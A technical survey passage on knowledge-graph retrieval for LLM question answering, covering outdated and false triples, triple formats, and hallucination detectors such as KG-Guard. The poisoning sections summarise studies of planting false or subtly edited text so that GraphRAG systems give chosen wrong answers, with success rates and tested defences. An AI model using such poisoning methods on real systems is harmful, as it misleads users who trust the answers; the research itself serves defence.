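An outdated triple was once true, and its dates can show that it no longer is. If the graph records that Humala's presidency ended in 2016, the model can infer that he is no longer president. Without an end date, the triple looks the same as a current fact. True facts about the wrong entity, such as the location of Sony Music's headquarters, are also irrelevant, but they are harder for a model to detect.

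When a retrieved fact conflicts with the model's memory, either could be wrong. People use retrieval partly to correct errors in the model's memory, so a system that rejected every conflicting fact would be of little use.

### Irrelevant facts

Canedo (2026), in *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, gave four recent language models prompts of 50 Wikidata triples. Every prompt contained the triples that led to the answer, and the rest came from the neighbourhood of the question's entities or from an unrelated question. F1 stayed at about 0.58 even when all the other triples were unrelated. It also barely changed on the 48 questions that models couldn't answer without a graph, so the models' memory doesn't explain the result.

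The necessary triples took up an average of 23 of the 50 places, so unrelated material filled little more than half the prompt on average. Longer prompts may be more distracting. Smaller models may also be more sensitive to distraction, since MissDiag found that NSM improved when deletions removed distracting triples.

Irrelevant facts are a much bigger problem when they replace the necessary ones. Canedo gave six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the triples for a different question and let them also use their own knowledge. F1 fell from 0.627 with the correct triples to 0.231. With the wrong triples, it was 0.551 on questions that the models could answer without a graph and 0.006 on the rest. The score doesn't separate false answers from abstentions, but it shows that nearly all the remaining correct answers came from memory. A model would have no memory of a company's private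 data to rely on.

### Corrupting a graph at random

Sui and colleagues tested false facts by damaging the DBpedia graphs in their OKGQA benchmark. They made four kinds of change:

- Swapping relations exchanges the relations of two triples. If the graph lists Lippmann as Marie Curie's adviser and Pierre as her husband, a swap would make Lippmann her husband and Pierre her adviser.
- Replacing relations gives a triple a different relation, chosen with a scoring model.
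- Rewiring edges replaces the second entity in a triple with one that has no direct link to the first, as in "Gabriel Lippmann, place of birth, Warsaw".
- Deleting edges removes triples, so it tests missing facts rather than false ones.

The researchers increased the share of changed triples and measured how many claims in the answers were supported by Wikipedia. With about half the triples changed, answers based on separate triples or paths scored lower than answers from a model that reasoned step by step without a graph. Scores fell less for answers based on subgraphs. When the researchers replaced relations, the graph's advantage lasted only until about 40% of the triples had changed.

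Sui and colleagues infer that graphs remain useful in practice, because Wikidata's volunteers make damage on that scale unlikely. They are probably right about Wikidata, but the test provides little evidence about what happens when the one fact a question needs is wrong.

OKGQA questions call for answers of whole paragraphs. Even when half the links in a typical graph are damaged, about 76 correct ones remain to support other claims in the answer. But a question about Lippmann's birthplace depends on a few specific triples. If one of them is false, everyone who asks may get a false answer, no matter how accurate the rest of the graph is.

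Random errors may also be easier to ignore than real ones. The formula for replacing relations picks the relation that the scoring model rates least likely, although the paper describes the resulting triples as similar in meaning to the originals. A model may disregard an absurd relation between Curie and Lippmann but accept a false claim that a French physicist was born in Paris.

The 50% threshold also depends on a weak baseline, GPT-4o with step-by-step reasoning. GPT-4o did better with worked examples, so using worked examples as the baseline would probably lower the threshold.

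### A few errors that bear on the answer

*RAG Safety* (2025) compared random errors with errors aimed at particular questions. The researchers added up to 20 false triples to each question's graph, which averaged about 4,200 triples, and left the true ones in place. The random triples linked the question's entity to arbitrary other entities, while the targeted triples supported plausible wrong answers.

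The table shows F1 on WebQSP. In GCR, a model trained on graphs proposes answers and a general-purpose model chooses among them. SubgraphRAG retrieves a subgraph and passes it to a general-purpose model.

| System | Original graph | Random false triples | Targeted false triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoG | 70.3 | 67.4 | 38.1 |
| GCR | 71.1 | 70.1 | 63.9 |
| G-Retriever | 52.4 | 52.2 | 46.3 |
| SubgraphRAG | 66.9 | 66.1 | 50.2 |

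RoG lost 3 points when the errors were random and 32 when they were targeted, although false triples made up less than 0.5% of the graph in both cases. A graph's error rate therefore does not reliably predict how many answers will be wrong. Retrieving subgraphs did not reliably protect against false triples, since SubgraphRAG lost far more points than GCR, which retrieves paths.

Some common scores would not have shown much of the damage. RoG still gave at least one correct answer to 76% of the questions, down from 86%. But its precision fell from 74% to 34%, because it listed false answers beside the true ones. Before the false triples were added, it correctly answered Spanish when asked which language is spoken in the place that appointed Michelle Bachelet to office. After they were added, it answered Italian, German, French and Spanish.

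Changing the language model helped only a little. The researchers ran RoG's retrieval with six models, from Llama 2 to GPT-4 and a March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3. Every model's F1 fell by 36% to 46% of its original value. GPT-4 still gave better answers than most of the others because it started with a higher score, but it wasn't much better at rejecting the false triples.

### False evidence in documents

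The experiments above put errors directly into a graph. Amamou, Gagnon and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation Based on Knowledge Graph*, instead built graphs from documents that were sometimes wrong or irrelevant. They used the Retrieval-Augmented Generation Benchmark (RGB), which has four tests:

- Noise mixes useful documents with irrelevant ones.
- Refusal supplies only irrelevant documents, so the system should decline to answer.
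- Combining sources asks questions whose answers depend on several documents.
- False evidence supplies documents that contain factual errors, which the system should notice and correct.

For each question, GPT-4o-mini built a graph from five documents. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini then answered either directly from the documents or through Microsoft's GraphRAG. The researchers tried GraphRAG with its default prompt, the benchmark's prompt, and two modified prompts, one that restricted the model to the retrieved facts and one that also let it use its own knowledge. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on two of the tests. The results for the test of combining sources are with no irrelevant documents.

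| System | False evidence, GPT-3.5 | False evidence, GPT-4o-mini | Combining sources, GPT-3.5 | Combining sources, GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text baseline | 9 | 71 | 55 | 82 |
| GraphRAG, default instructions | 7 | 8 | 82 | 87 |
| GraphRAG, benchmark's instructions | 1 | 11 | 84 | 80 |
| GraphRAG, retrieved facts only | 3 | 0 | 87 | 88 |
| GraphRAG, retrieved facts and own knowledge | 24 | 35 | 87 | 87 |

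Unmodified GraphRAG brought limited improvement overall. It helped GPT-3.5 combine sources much better, but helped GPT-4o-mini by only five points. In the noise test, GraphRAG with its default instructions held up best for GPT-3.5. For GPT-4o-mini, the graph versions beat plain text only at the lowest noise level.

No system declined as many questions as it should have. The prompt that restricted the model to retrieved facts worked best, but with it GPT-4o-mini declined only 43% of the questions it should have declined, and GPT-3.5 declined 33%. With GraphRAG's default instructions, GPT-4o-mini declined 13%.

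The paper's scores for false evidence need care because its measures conflict. When the prompt allowed GPT-4o-mini to use its own knowledge, the modified system reportedly detected every error and corrected 86% of them, but its accuracy was only 35%. The text baseline detected only 77% of the errors, all of which it corrected, yet it was much more accurate.

Both measures agree when the text and graph systems use the benchmark's instructions. With those instructions, GPT-4o-mini corrected the false evidence for 71% to 77% of questions when given text, but only 11% to 13% when given the graph. The graph itself therefore seems to have made false evidence harder to notice. Extraction may have removed surrounding details that would have exposed the errors, which is a reason to keep the source text alongside the triples, as TCR-QF does.

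### When a model follows a false fact

Without any documents, GPT-4o-mini answered 96% of the false-evidence questions correctly. It changed many of those answers when the documents contradicted them, so a model's ability to answer correctly on its own doesn't reliably prevent false documents from misleading it.

Earlier studies seem to disagree about whether models rely on their memory or the prompt. *Conflicts in Texts* (2025), a survey of this research, describes a finding that may reconcile them. Models readily accept retrieved evidence when it is coherent and nothing else in the prompt contradicts it. When the prompt contains conflicting evidence, they tend to favour whatever matches their memory. A graph that returns one false birthplace for Lippmann would then be more likely to mislead the model than one that returns two conflicting birthplaces.

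Instructions also affect whether a model relies on the retrieved facts or its own knowledge. When Canedo supplied no facts but told models to use only the facts provided, F1 was 0.035, compared with 0.299 when the prompt let them use their own knowledge. The restriction can stop a model from inventing an answer when the graph has nothing relevant, but it also stops the model from correcting the graph. Amamou and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini answered none of the questions with false evidence correctly under the restricted prompt, although that prompt produced the most refusals when evidence was absent.

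Some systems try to detect conflicts automatically. *TruthfulRAG* (2025) measures how uncertain a model is about its answer with and without a path from the graph. If $H$ is that uncertainty, the change for a path is

$$\Delta H = H_{\text{with path}} - H_{\text{without path}}$$

A positive value suggests that the path contradicts what the model learned in training. The system uses such paths to make the model answer from the retrieved facts. This would help if the model had wrongly learned that Lippmann was born in France and the retrieved triples were correct. But if the model had correctly learned Luxembourg and the graph wrongly listed Paris, the same method could replace a true answer with a false one.

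A faithfulness check wouldn't reveal a mistake in the retrieved facts. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes* (2026), which studies how models turn triples into text, tells its judge to treat every triple as true, even one with a period running from 2000 to 1900, so an answer that repeats those impossible dates gets full marks for faithfulness.

### Deliberate poisoning

Poisoning means planting false information in a system's sources so that it gives wrong answers. *GraphRAG under Fire* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared text and graph retrieval on four sets of about 300 questions each, after adding roughly 105 to 165 tokens of false text per question, about the length of a short passage. The table shows the percentage of targeted questions that the systems then answered wrongly.

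| Question set | Text retrieval, simple poisoning | GraphRAG, simple poisoning | GraphRAG, poisoning designed for graphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 88.4 | 57.6 | 89.2 |
| Geography | 71.6 | 59.3 | 76.1 |
| Medicine | 69.5 | 58.9 | 75.8 |
| Cybersecurity | 97.4 | 68.4 | 96.4 |

GraphRAG resisted simple false text better than text retrieval did. The model that built the graph sometimes left out the false claim, and the search ranked entities with many connections higher, which put isolated claims at a disadvantage. When the false text was designed for graphs, GraphRAG was about as vulnerable as text retrieval had been to the simple false text.

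These figures count any wrong answer, including mistakes the systems might have made anyway. When Liang and colleagues counted only the false answers they chose in advance, the graph-specific version still succeeded on 74% to 95% of questions. Answers to other questions didn't change, so a routine accuracy test could easily miss the problem.

*KEPo* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that poisoning attacks designed for text retrieval were up to 80% less successful against GraphRAG, but it warns that graph systems are still not robust. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) describes a consensus that a graph gives attackers another target rather than adding a defence. It also notes that the studies' percentages aren't directly comparable, because each study uses its own data and definition of success.

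Small edits to trusted documents can also make answers less accurate. Wen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs*, changed 60 of the 134,072 words in a text taken from Wikipedia's article on the Russo-Ukrainian War. The edits added no false facts but made it less clear which words referred to the same entity, so the software split entities and lost the links between them. Accuracy fell from 95% to 50% on GraphRAG and from 90% to 45% on LightRAG. Replacing words with synonyms, without targeting those references, lowered accuracy by only 5 to 10 points.

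The study used only 20 to 30 questions per document, so these percentages are imprecise. It also didn't include a text-retrieval system for comparison, which might suffer less from this kind of edit because it doesn't depend on merging entities across a whole document. The accuracy scores don't show how many of the lost answers became false rather than abstentions.

### Which defences helped

Liang and colleagues tested five defences against the poisoning designed for graphs:

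| Defence | Result |
|---|---|
| Rephrasing the question | Success fell by 0 to 3 percentage points |
| Letting the model use its own knowledge | Success fell by 1 to 6 points |
| Comparing the reasoning behind three answers | Stopped about 10% of attempts on geography and medicine, and did not work on cybersecurity |
| Flagging text with statistically unusual wording | Little better than chance for false text written by GPT-4o |
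| Labelling each source's trustworthiness | Success on MuSiQue fell from 89.2% to 45.7% |

Trust labels helped most, but they might help less in practice than they did in the test. The researchers knew which passages were false and rated those 3 out of 5 and the others 5 out of 5. Someone building a real system has to rate sources without knowing which are false. Labels also wouldn't catch the edits that Wen and colleagues made, because those were in a source that would normally get a high rating. The automatic detectors in that study missed nearly all of the edits.

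The system's design can also matter. *RAG Safety* found that targeted triples reduced GCR's F1 by 10% and RoG's by 36%, even when RoG used GPT-3.5, the same general-purpose model that GCR used to choose its answers. GCR may have lost less because it has one model propose answers and another choose among them, but the two systems also retrieve paths differently.

Models should prefer newer facts when a graph contains outdated ones, but this preference can lead them to accept a false claim with a newer date. Liang and colleagues found that false claims succeeded about 18 points less often when the text didn't present them as newer than the true ones. A system should therefore check where a date came from before using it to replace an established fact.

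Anyone who can edit the graph or its source documents can alter the system's answers without changing the prompt. Builders can limit who can edit them, record the source and date of every triple, and have a person review changes to facts that people often ask about, such as drug doses.

A builder can also test the system on a copy of the graph in which the triples needed for a sample of questions have plausible false values. The test should count how often the system repeats the false value, gives the right answer, abstains or reports a conflict. It should report these counts separately for questions that the model can answer without a graph, because the model can't rely on memory to reject false values for private or recent facts.

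## Wrong answers from correct facts and how to catch them

A language model can give a false answer even when the prompt contains the correct facts. In the tests for *KG-Guard*, Llama 4 Scout, a Meta model from 2025, answered questions using subgraphs retrieved from Freebase and Wikidata. When the subgraph contained a gold answer, roughly two fifths of the answers the model returned were still wrong. It abstained on only 1% to 11% of these questions, depending on the question set.

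Some of those errors may have other causes. A subgraph can contain the answer but lack some of the triples that lead to it, and many WebQSP and CWQ gold answers are faulty. But GPT-4o missed some answers on KGQAGen-10k even when it had exactly the facts it needed, so better retrieval alone won't remove every error.

### From a subgraph to lines of text

For the question about the country where Marie Curie's doctoral adviser was born, software might write the subgraph out as these lines:

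```
Marie Curie | doctoral advisor | Gabriel Lippmann
Gabriel Lippmann | award received | Nobel Prize in Physics
Gabriel Lippmann | place of birth | Bonnevoie
Bonnevoie | country | Luxembourg
```

None of the lines mentions France, so a model that still answers "France" is probably relying on its memory.

The list also makes some of the graph's structure harder to see. Lippmann is a single point with several links in the graph, but in the list the model has to connect the name at the end of the first line with the same name at the start of the third. In a longer list, dozens of unrelated lines may separate the two.

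The triples in a subgraph have no natural order, so a system must choose one when it writes them into the prompt. Four triples can be ordered in 24 ways, and 20 triples in about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$. Every order contains the same facts, but *FuseRAG* (2026) reports that the model's output can differ substantially between orders, because models tend to miss material in the middle of the prompt.

The order of retrieved material often has a modest measured effect. In *Path Pooling*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) reordered the triples that an existing system had retrieved for CWQ questions to put the most relevant nearest the question. F1 rose by 0.6 to 2.3 points across four Llama and Qwen models. For ordinary text, *Do RAG Systems Really Suffer From Positional Bias?* (2025) found that moving the relevant passage changed accuracy by up to 5 points in controlled tests, but reordering the passages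 made little difference with realistic search results.

Adding more triples helps only up to a point. In the *Path Pooling* tests, increasing the number of triples from 100 to 200 lowered F1 by 0.2 to 1.0 points when the order stayed the same. Selecting triples better helped more than adding them. Llama 3.1 70B scored 55.8 with 25 carefully selected triples and 52.8 with 200 from the original search.

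Relation names matter because they show what each link means. Canedo compared seven ways of writing the same 50 triples, two of which showed relations only as Wikidata codes. In those formats, "doctoral advisor" becomes P184, which is useful only if the model has learned the code. Length didn't predict accuracy. The average ranged from 644 tokens for prose to 2,383 for N-Triples, a database format that was among the most accurate.

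### Triples, sentences and code

*KG-LLM-Bench* (Markowitz, Galiya and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on subgraphs of 200 facts about countries, written in five formats. Some tasks required checking whether a fact was present, while others required counting relations or finding the shortest path between two entities.

A simple JSON layout that groups facts by their first entity had the highest average accuracy, 42%. A plain list of triples did nearly as well and used about 2,600 tokens, compared with 4,500 for the JSON layout. JSON-LD, a more elaborate format that includes web identifiers, used 13,500 tokens and had the lowest average accuracy, 34%.

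The best format also depended on the model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best with RDF Turtle, which was one of the weakest formats on average, and GPT-4o mini did best with the plain list. Choosing the right format could improve overall performance by up to 17.5 percentage points.

Larger models may be less sensitive to format. *Lost in Serialization* (2025) tested models on abstract graph problems instead of factual questions. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B scored about 88% with three of the four formats. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model did best with JSON, but scored only 34%.

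Builders sometimes turn triples into sentences because models learn mostly from ordinary prose. *Large Language Models Can Better Understand Knowledge Graphs Than We Thought* (Dai, Hua and colleagues, 2024) found that this may not help. Models were given either a Wikipedia text or the triples that people had extracted from it. GPT-4 answered 75.5% of one-hop questions correctly from shuffled triples and 59.2% from the text. On three-hop questions, it scored 25.3% from the triples and 17.7% from the text.

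That comparison favours triples, because the researchers generated the questions from them and the texts contained extra material. *Enhancing Large Language Models with Reliable Knowledge Graphs* (2025) describes a case in which GPT-3.5 answered a common-sense question correctly from sentences but struggled with the same knowledge in triples. This is another reason to test formats on the model a system will use, though one case can't establish that sentences work better in general.

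Rewriting triples as sentences can also change the facts. *OMNIA* (2026) used a language model to turn 500 candidate triples, some of them false, into sentences. With a simple prompt, the model changed the meaning of 38. When the prompt told it to convert each triple as written, whether or not it was true, it changed none. This matters when a graph contradicts the model's memory, since a model that "corrects" Lippmann's birthplace while rewriting the triple would remove the fact the user needs. A fixed template such as "X was born in Y" avoids that risk.

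### Attention and alignment with the facts

Li and colleagues looked for signs of these failures inside the model. They analysed Llama-2-7b-chat's answers to 5,000 one-hop film questions from the MetaQA dataset. Every prompt included the triples needed to answer the question.

Their first measure, Path Reliance Degree (PRD), concerns attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier part of the text influences the next word. Let $\alpha_S$ be the share of attention on the shortest path from the question's entity to the gold answer, and $\alpha_{\bar S}$ the share on everything else. PRD averages the difference over the model's $L$ layers, the $H$ attention units in each layer, and the words of the answer $A$:

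$$\mathrm{PRD} = \frac{1}{LH|A|}\sum_{l,h,i}\left(\alpha_{l,h,i,S} - \alpha_{l,h,i,\bar S}\right)$$

The second measure, the Semantic Alignment Score (SAS), compares the model's internal representation of each answer word, $\mathbf{h}_t$, with its representation of each relevant triple, $\mathbf{g}_i$. It takes the closest match for each word and averages over the $T$ words:

$$\mathrm{SAS} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\max_i \cos(\mathbf{h}_t, \mathbf{g}_i)$$

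A high SAS means the answer's representation is close to at least one supplied fact. Li and colleagues interpret a low score as a sign that the model is relying on its memory.

Hallucinated answers had lower alignment (SAS) and slightly higher path reliance (PRD), with average differences of 0.60 and 0.18 standard deviations, respectively. The researchers describe high path reliance as a shortcut, but that label is questionable for one-hop questions, where the path is the triple that contains the answer and the model should attend to it.

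A follow-up by the same team, *Why LLMs Hallucinate on Structured Knowledge* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026), extended the analysis to two-hop questions and tables. The researchers grouped the answers by whether each measure was high or low. The table shows the percentage of answers in each group that were hallucinated.

| Attention to the path | Alignment with the facts | One-hop | Two-hop | Tables |
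|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High | 5.0 | 14.8 | 80.9 |
| High | High | 9.5 | 36.4 | 84.1 |
| High | Low | 10.9 | 54.4 | 85.9 |
| Low | Low | 22.2 | 18.4 | 87.5 |

Answers with low alignment were more often wrong, whether attention to the path was high or low. Among these answers, high attention went with fewer errors on one-hop questions but far more on two-hop questions. The follow-up found similar overall differences in Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. The researchers acknowledge that these are correlations, so they don't show that poor alignment causes hallucination.

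The original study also trained a detector on the two measures and on surface features such as answer length, repetition and the number of commas. The detector's AUC, the probability that it ranks a random hallucinated answer as riskier than a random correct one, was 0.834 for Llama 2 and 0.853 for Qwen2.5-7B, where 0.5 is chance. The best of six other methods, based on the model's confidence or on similarity to the gold answer, scored 0.691 and 0.504 respectively.

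The detector caught 52% of Llama's hallucinations and 55% of Qwen's. Of the answers it flagged, 44% and 60% were false alarms.

The two internal measures account for only part of this performance. Without the surface features, the AUC fell to 0.657 for Llama and 0.673 for Qwen. The follow-up reports AUCs of 0.833 and 0.851 for the two measures alone, but the original paper reports the same figures with surface features included. Both measures also depend on the path to the gold answer, so a live system couldn't calculate them without already having that answer.

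### How information flows through the model

Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* as "a graph perspective". Their graphs map how information flows inside a language model while it answers from ordinary text passages, and are not knowledge graphs. The points represent words at different layers of the model, and the arrows show how strongly one point influences another.

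The researchers built these maps for 500 correct and 500 incorrect answers from each of three multi-hop question sets, using Llama 3 8B. Correct answers had longer chains of influence and more connections, and depended less on any single point. They also involved more activity in the model's middle layers, where it combines information from different parts of the prompt. Qwen3 8B showed similar differences. Some of the wrong answers may reflect evidence missing from the passages the search returned.

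A second test used 667 questions whose prompts contained both useful and distracting passages. When Llama 3 answered correctly, the words of the question influenced one another more in the early layers. When it answered incorrectly, the question connected more strongly to answer words taken from the passages. Guo and colleagues conclude that the model was choosing text that resembled the question before it had fully processed the question.

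The researchers then changed the model's attention while it answered, without retraining it. In the early layers, they increased attention among the question's words by 50% and cut attention to the retrieved text by 50%. In later layers, they strengthened the link between the question and the answer in progress. Accuracy rose from 56.5% to 61.6%, or about 34 more correct answers out of 667. The researchers had found the pattern that this method targets in the same 667 questions, so the gain could be smaller on new ones. The method also requires access to the model's internal calculations, which commercial services rarely provide.

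Li and colleagues emphasise that models fall back on memory, while Guo and colleagues emphasise that models rely too much on retrieved text that only seems relevant. Either failure could produce the same wrong answer. If the Curie prompt also included "Gabriel Lippmann | country of citizenship | France", the model could answer "France" from memory or because it confused citizenship with birthplace. An instruction to use only the supplied facts might prevent the first error but not the second.

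### Checking claims against the triples

A system can check an answer without access to the model's internals. The simplest method splits the answer into claims and looks for each one among the retrieved triples. This method would reject the false claim "Lippmann was born in France", but it would also reject the true claim "Lippmann was born in Luxembourg", because no single triple contains it. To accept the true claim, the checker has to combine the triple that gives his birthplace with the one that gives that place's country.

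A model judge can make that connection, but it can also miss errors. In KG-Guard's tests, GPT-5-mini received the question, the retrieved triples, the answer and the answering model's explanation. It caught 45% of the wrong answers on WebQSP, 77% on CWQ and 71% on PUGG, a set of Polish questions answered from Wikidata. These rates are for factual errors as the benchmarks define them, meaning answers that were not among the gold answers.

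### Classifying answers with a graph-based detector

KG-Guard itself is a small program that judges each answer from its position in the subgraph:

1. It converts the question and the names of entities and relations into numbers that represent their meaning.
2. It marks the entities in the question and those that the language model gave as answers.
3. It adds a point for the question and links it to the question's entities.
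4. It passes information between neighbouring points, so that each answer's representation reflects the facts around it.
5. It combines that representation with the question and estimates the probability that the answer is wrong.

In the Curie example, Luxembourg would connect to Curie through the birthplace of her adviser, Lippmann, while France might connect only through his citizenship. The detector learns from labelled examples which connections tend to suit which questions.

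The detector's F1 was 82.0 on WebQSP, 87.4 on CWQ and 84.3 on PUGG. Those scores look less impressive compared with flagging every answer as wrong, which would score 65.9, 83.5 and 83.5. Flagging every answer scores high on CWQ and PUGG because about 72% of the answers there were wrong.

F1 also doesn't directly measure how many correct answers a detector flags. The next table gives this as a percentage, calculated from the published scores and the share of wrong answers in each set. KG-Guard's figures are ranges because its published averages don't agree exactly. SelfCheckGPT, the third method, runs the same question ten times and flags answers that rarely recur.

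| Check | WebQSP: wrong caught | WebQSP: correct flagged | CWQ: wrong caught | CWQ: correct flagged | PUGG: wrong caught | PUGG: correct flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KG-Guard | 81 | 10–14 | 90 | 33–38 | 94 | 58–66 |
| GPT-5-mini as judge | 45 | 8 | 77 | 14 | 71 | 9 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 70 | 57 | 87 | 52 | 86 | 39 |

KG-Guard caught the most wrong answers on all three sets, but on PUGG it also flagged most of the correct ones. GPT-5-mini missed more wrong answers but flagged far fewer correct ones. Which is better depends on whether missing a wrong answer is worse than rejecting a correct one.

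KG-Guard takes little compute to run, since it has about 358 million parameters and makes no language-model calls. But it needs labelled answers, and the researchers trained a separate version for each combination of answering model and retrieval method. Which method scores higher can also depend on the system that produced the answers. When G-Retriever produced them, GPT-5-mini's F1 was 86 to 91 across the three sets, compared with 77 to 87 for KG-Guard.

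### Revising, citing a path or abstaining

A system can send flagged answers back to the language model for another attempt. Up to five rounds of feedback from KG-Guard raised the F1 of final answers by 13.0 to 14.5 points, mostly in the first round. On CWQ, F1 rose from 57.2 to 71.7. Only 40% of CWQ questions had a gold answer in the retrieved subgraph, so these scores can't cover the whole set and probably cover only questions whose correct answer was available to find.

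Another option is to make the model cite the triples behind its answer. Ordinary software can then check that the cited triples are all in the subgraph and together link the question's entity to the answer. This would expose an answer of "France" that came only from memory, because the model would have no path to cite. It wouldn't expose one that cited Lippmann's citizenship, since that path exists but doesn't answer the question. The model may also have chosen its answer first and produced the citation afterward to justify it. A system such as GraphRAGProv avoids this last problem by taking the answer directly from a database query.

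In the KG-Guard tests, citations gave a model judge only limited help. When GPT-5-mini was also given the cited triples and a summary of the reasoning, it caught 45% of wrong answers on WebQSP, up from 42%, and 71% on PUGG, down from 72%.

A system can also withhold answers that fail a check. Withholding every answer that KG-Guard flagged would reduce the share of wrong answers among those shown from 49% to about 17% on WebQSP and from 72% to about 28% on CWQ. On CWQ, users would also lose about a third of the correct answers. KG-Guard produces a probability, so a builder can raise the threshold for flagging to keep more correct answers or lower it to catch more errors.

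### Errors that these checks can pass

All these checks depend on the retrieved graph being accurate. If the graph wrongly listed Paris as Lippmann's birthplace, the model could cite a complete path to "France", and a judge that relied on the triples might reject the correct answer, "Luxembourg".

Missing facts cause a similar problem, because an incomplete list can pass a check of each claim it contains. When the retrieved subgraph contained no gold answer, Llama 4 Scout abstained on only 39% of WebQSP questions and 55% of CWQ questions. KG-Guard could flag the model's wrong answers to the rest, but trying again with the same subgraph couldn't correct them, because the system had never retrieved the facts it needed.

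A detector trained on gold answers still depends on the graph being correct if those answers come from the same graph. For example, a detector trained on WebQSP would learn to label the dataset's outdated answer for the president of Peru as correct, and only a comparison with a newer or independent source would reveal the error.
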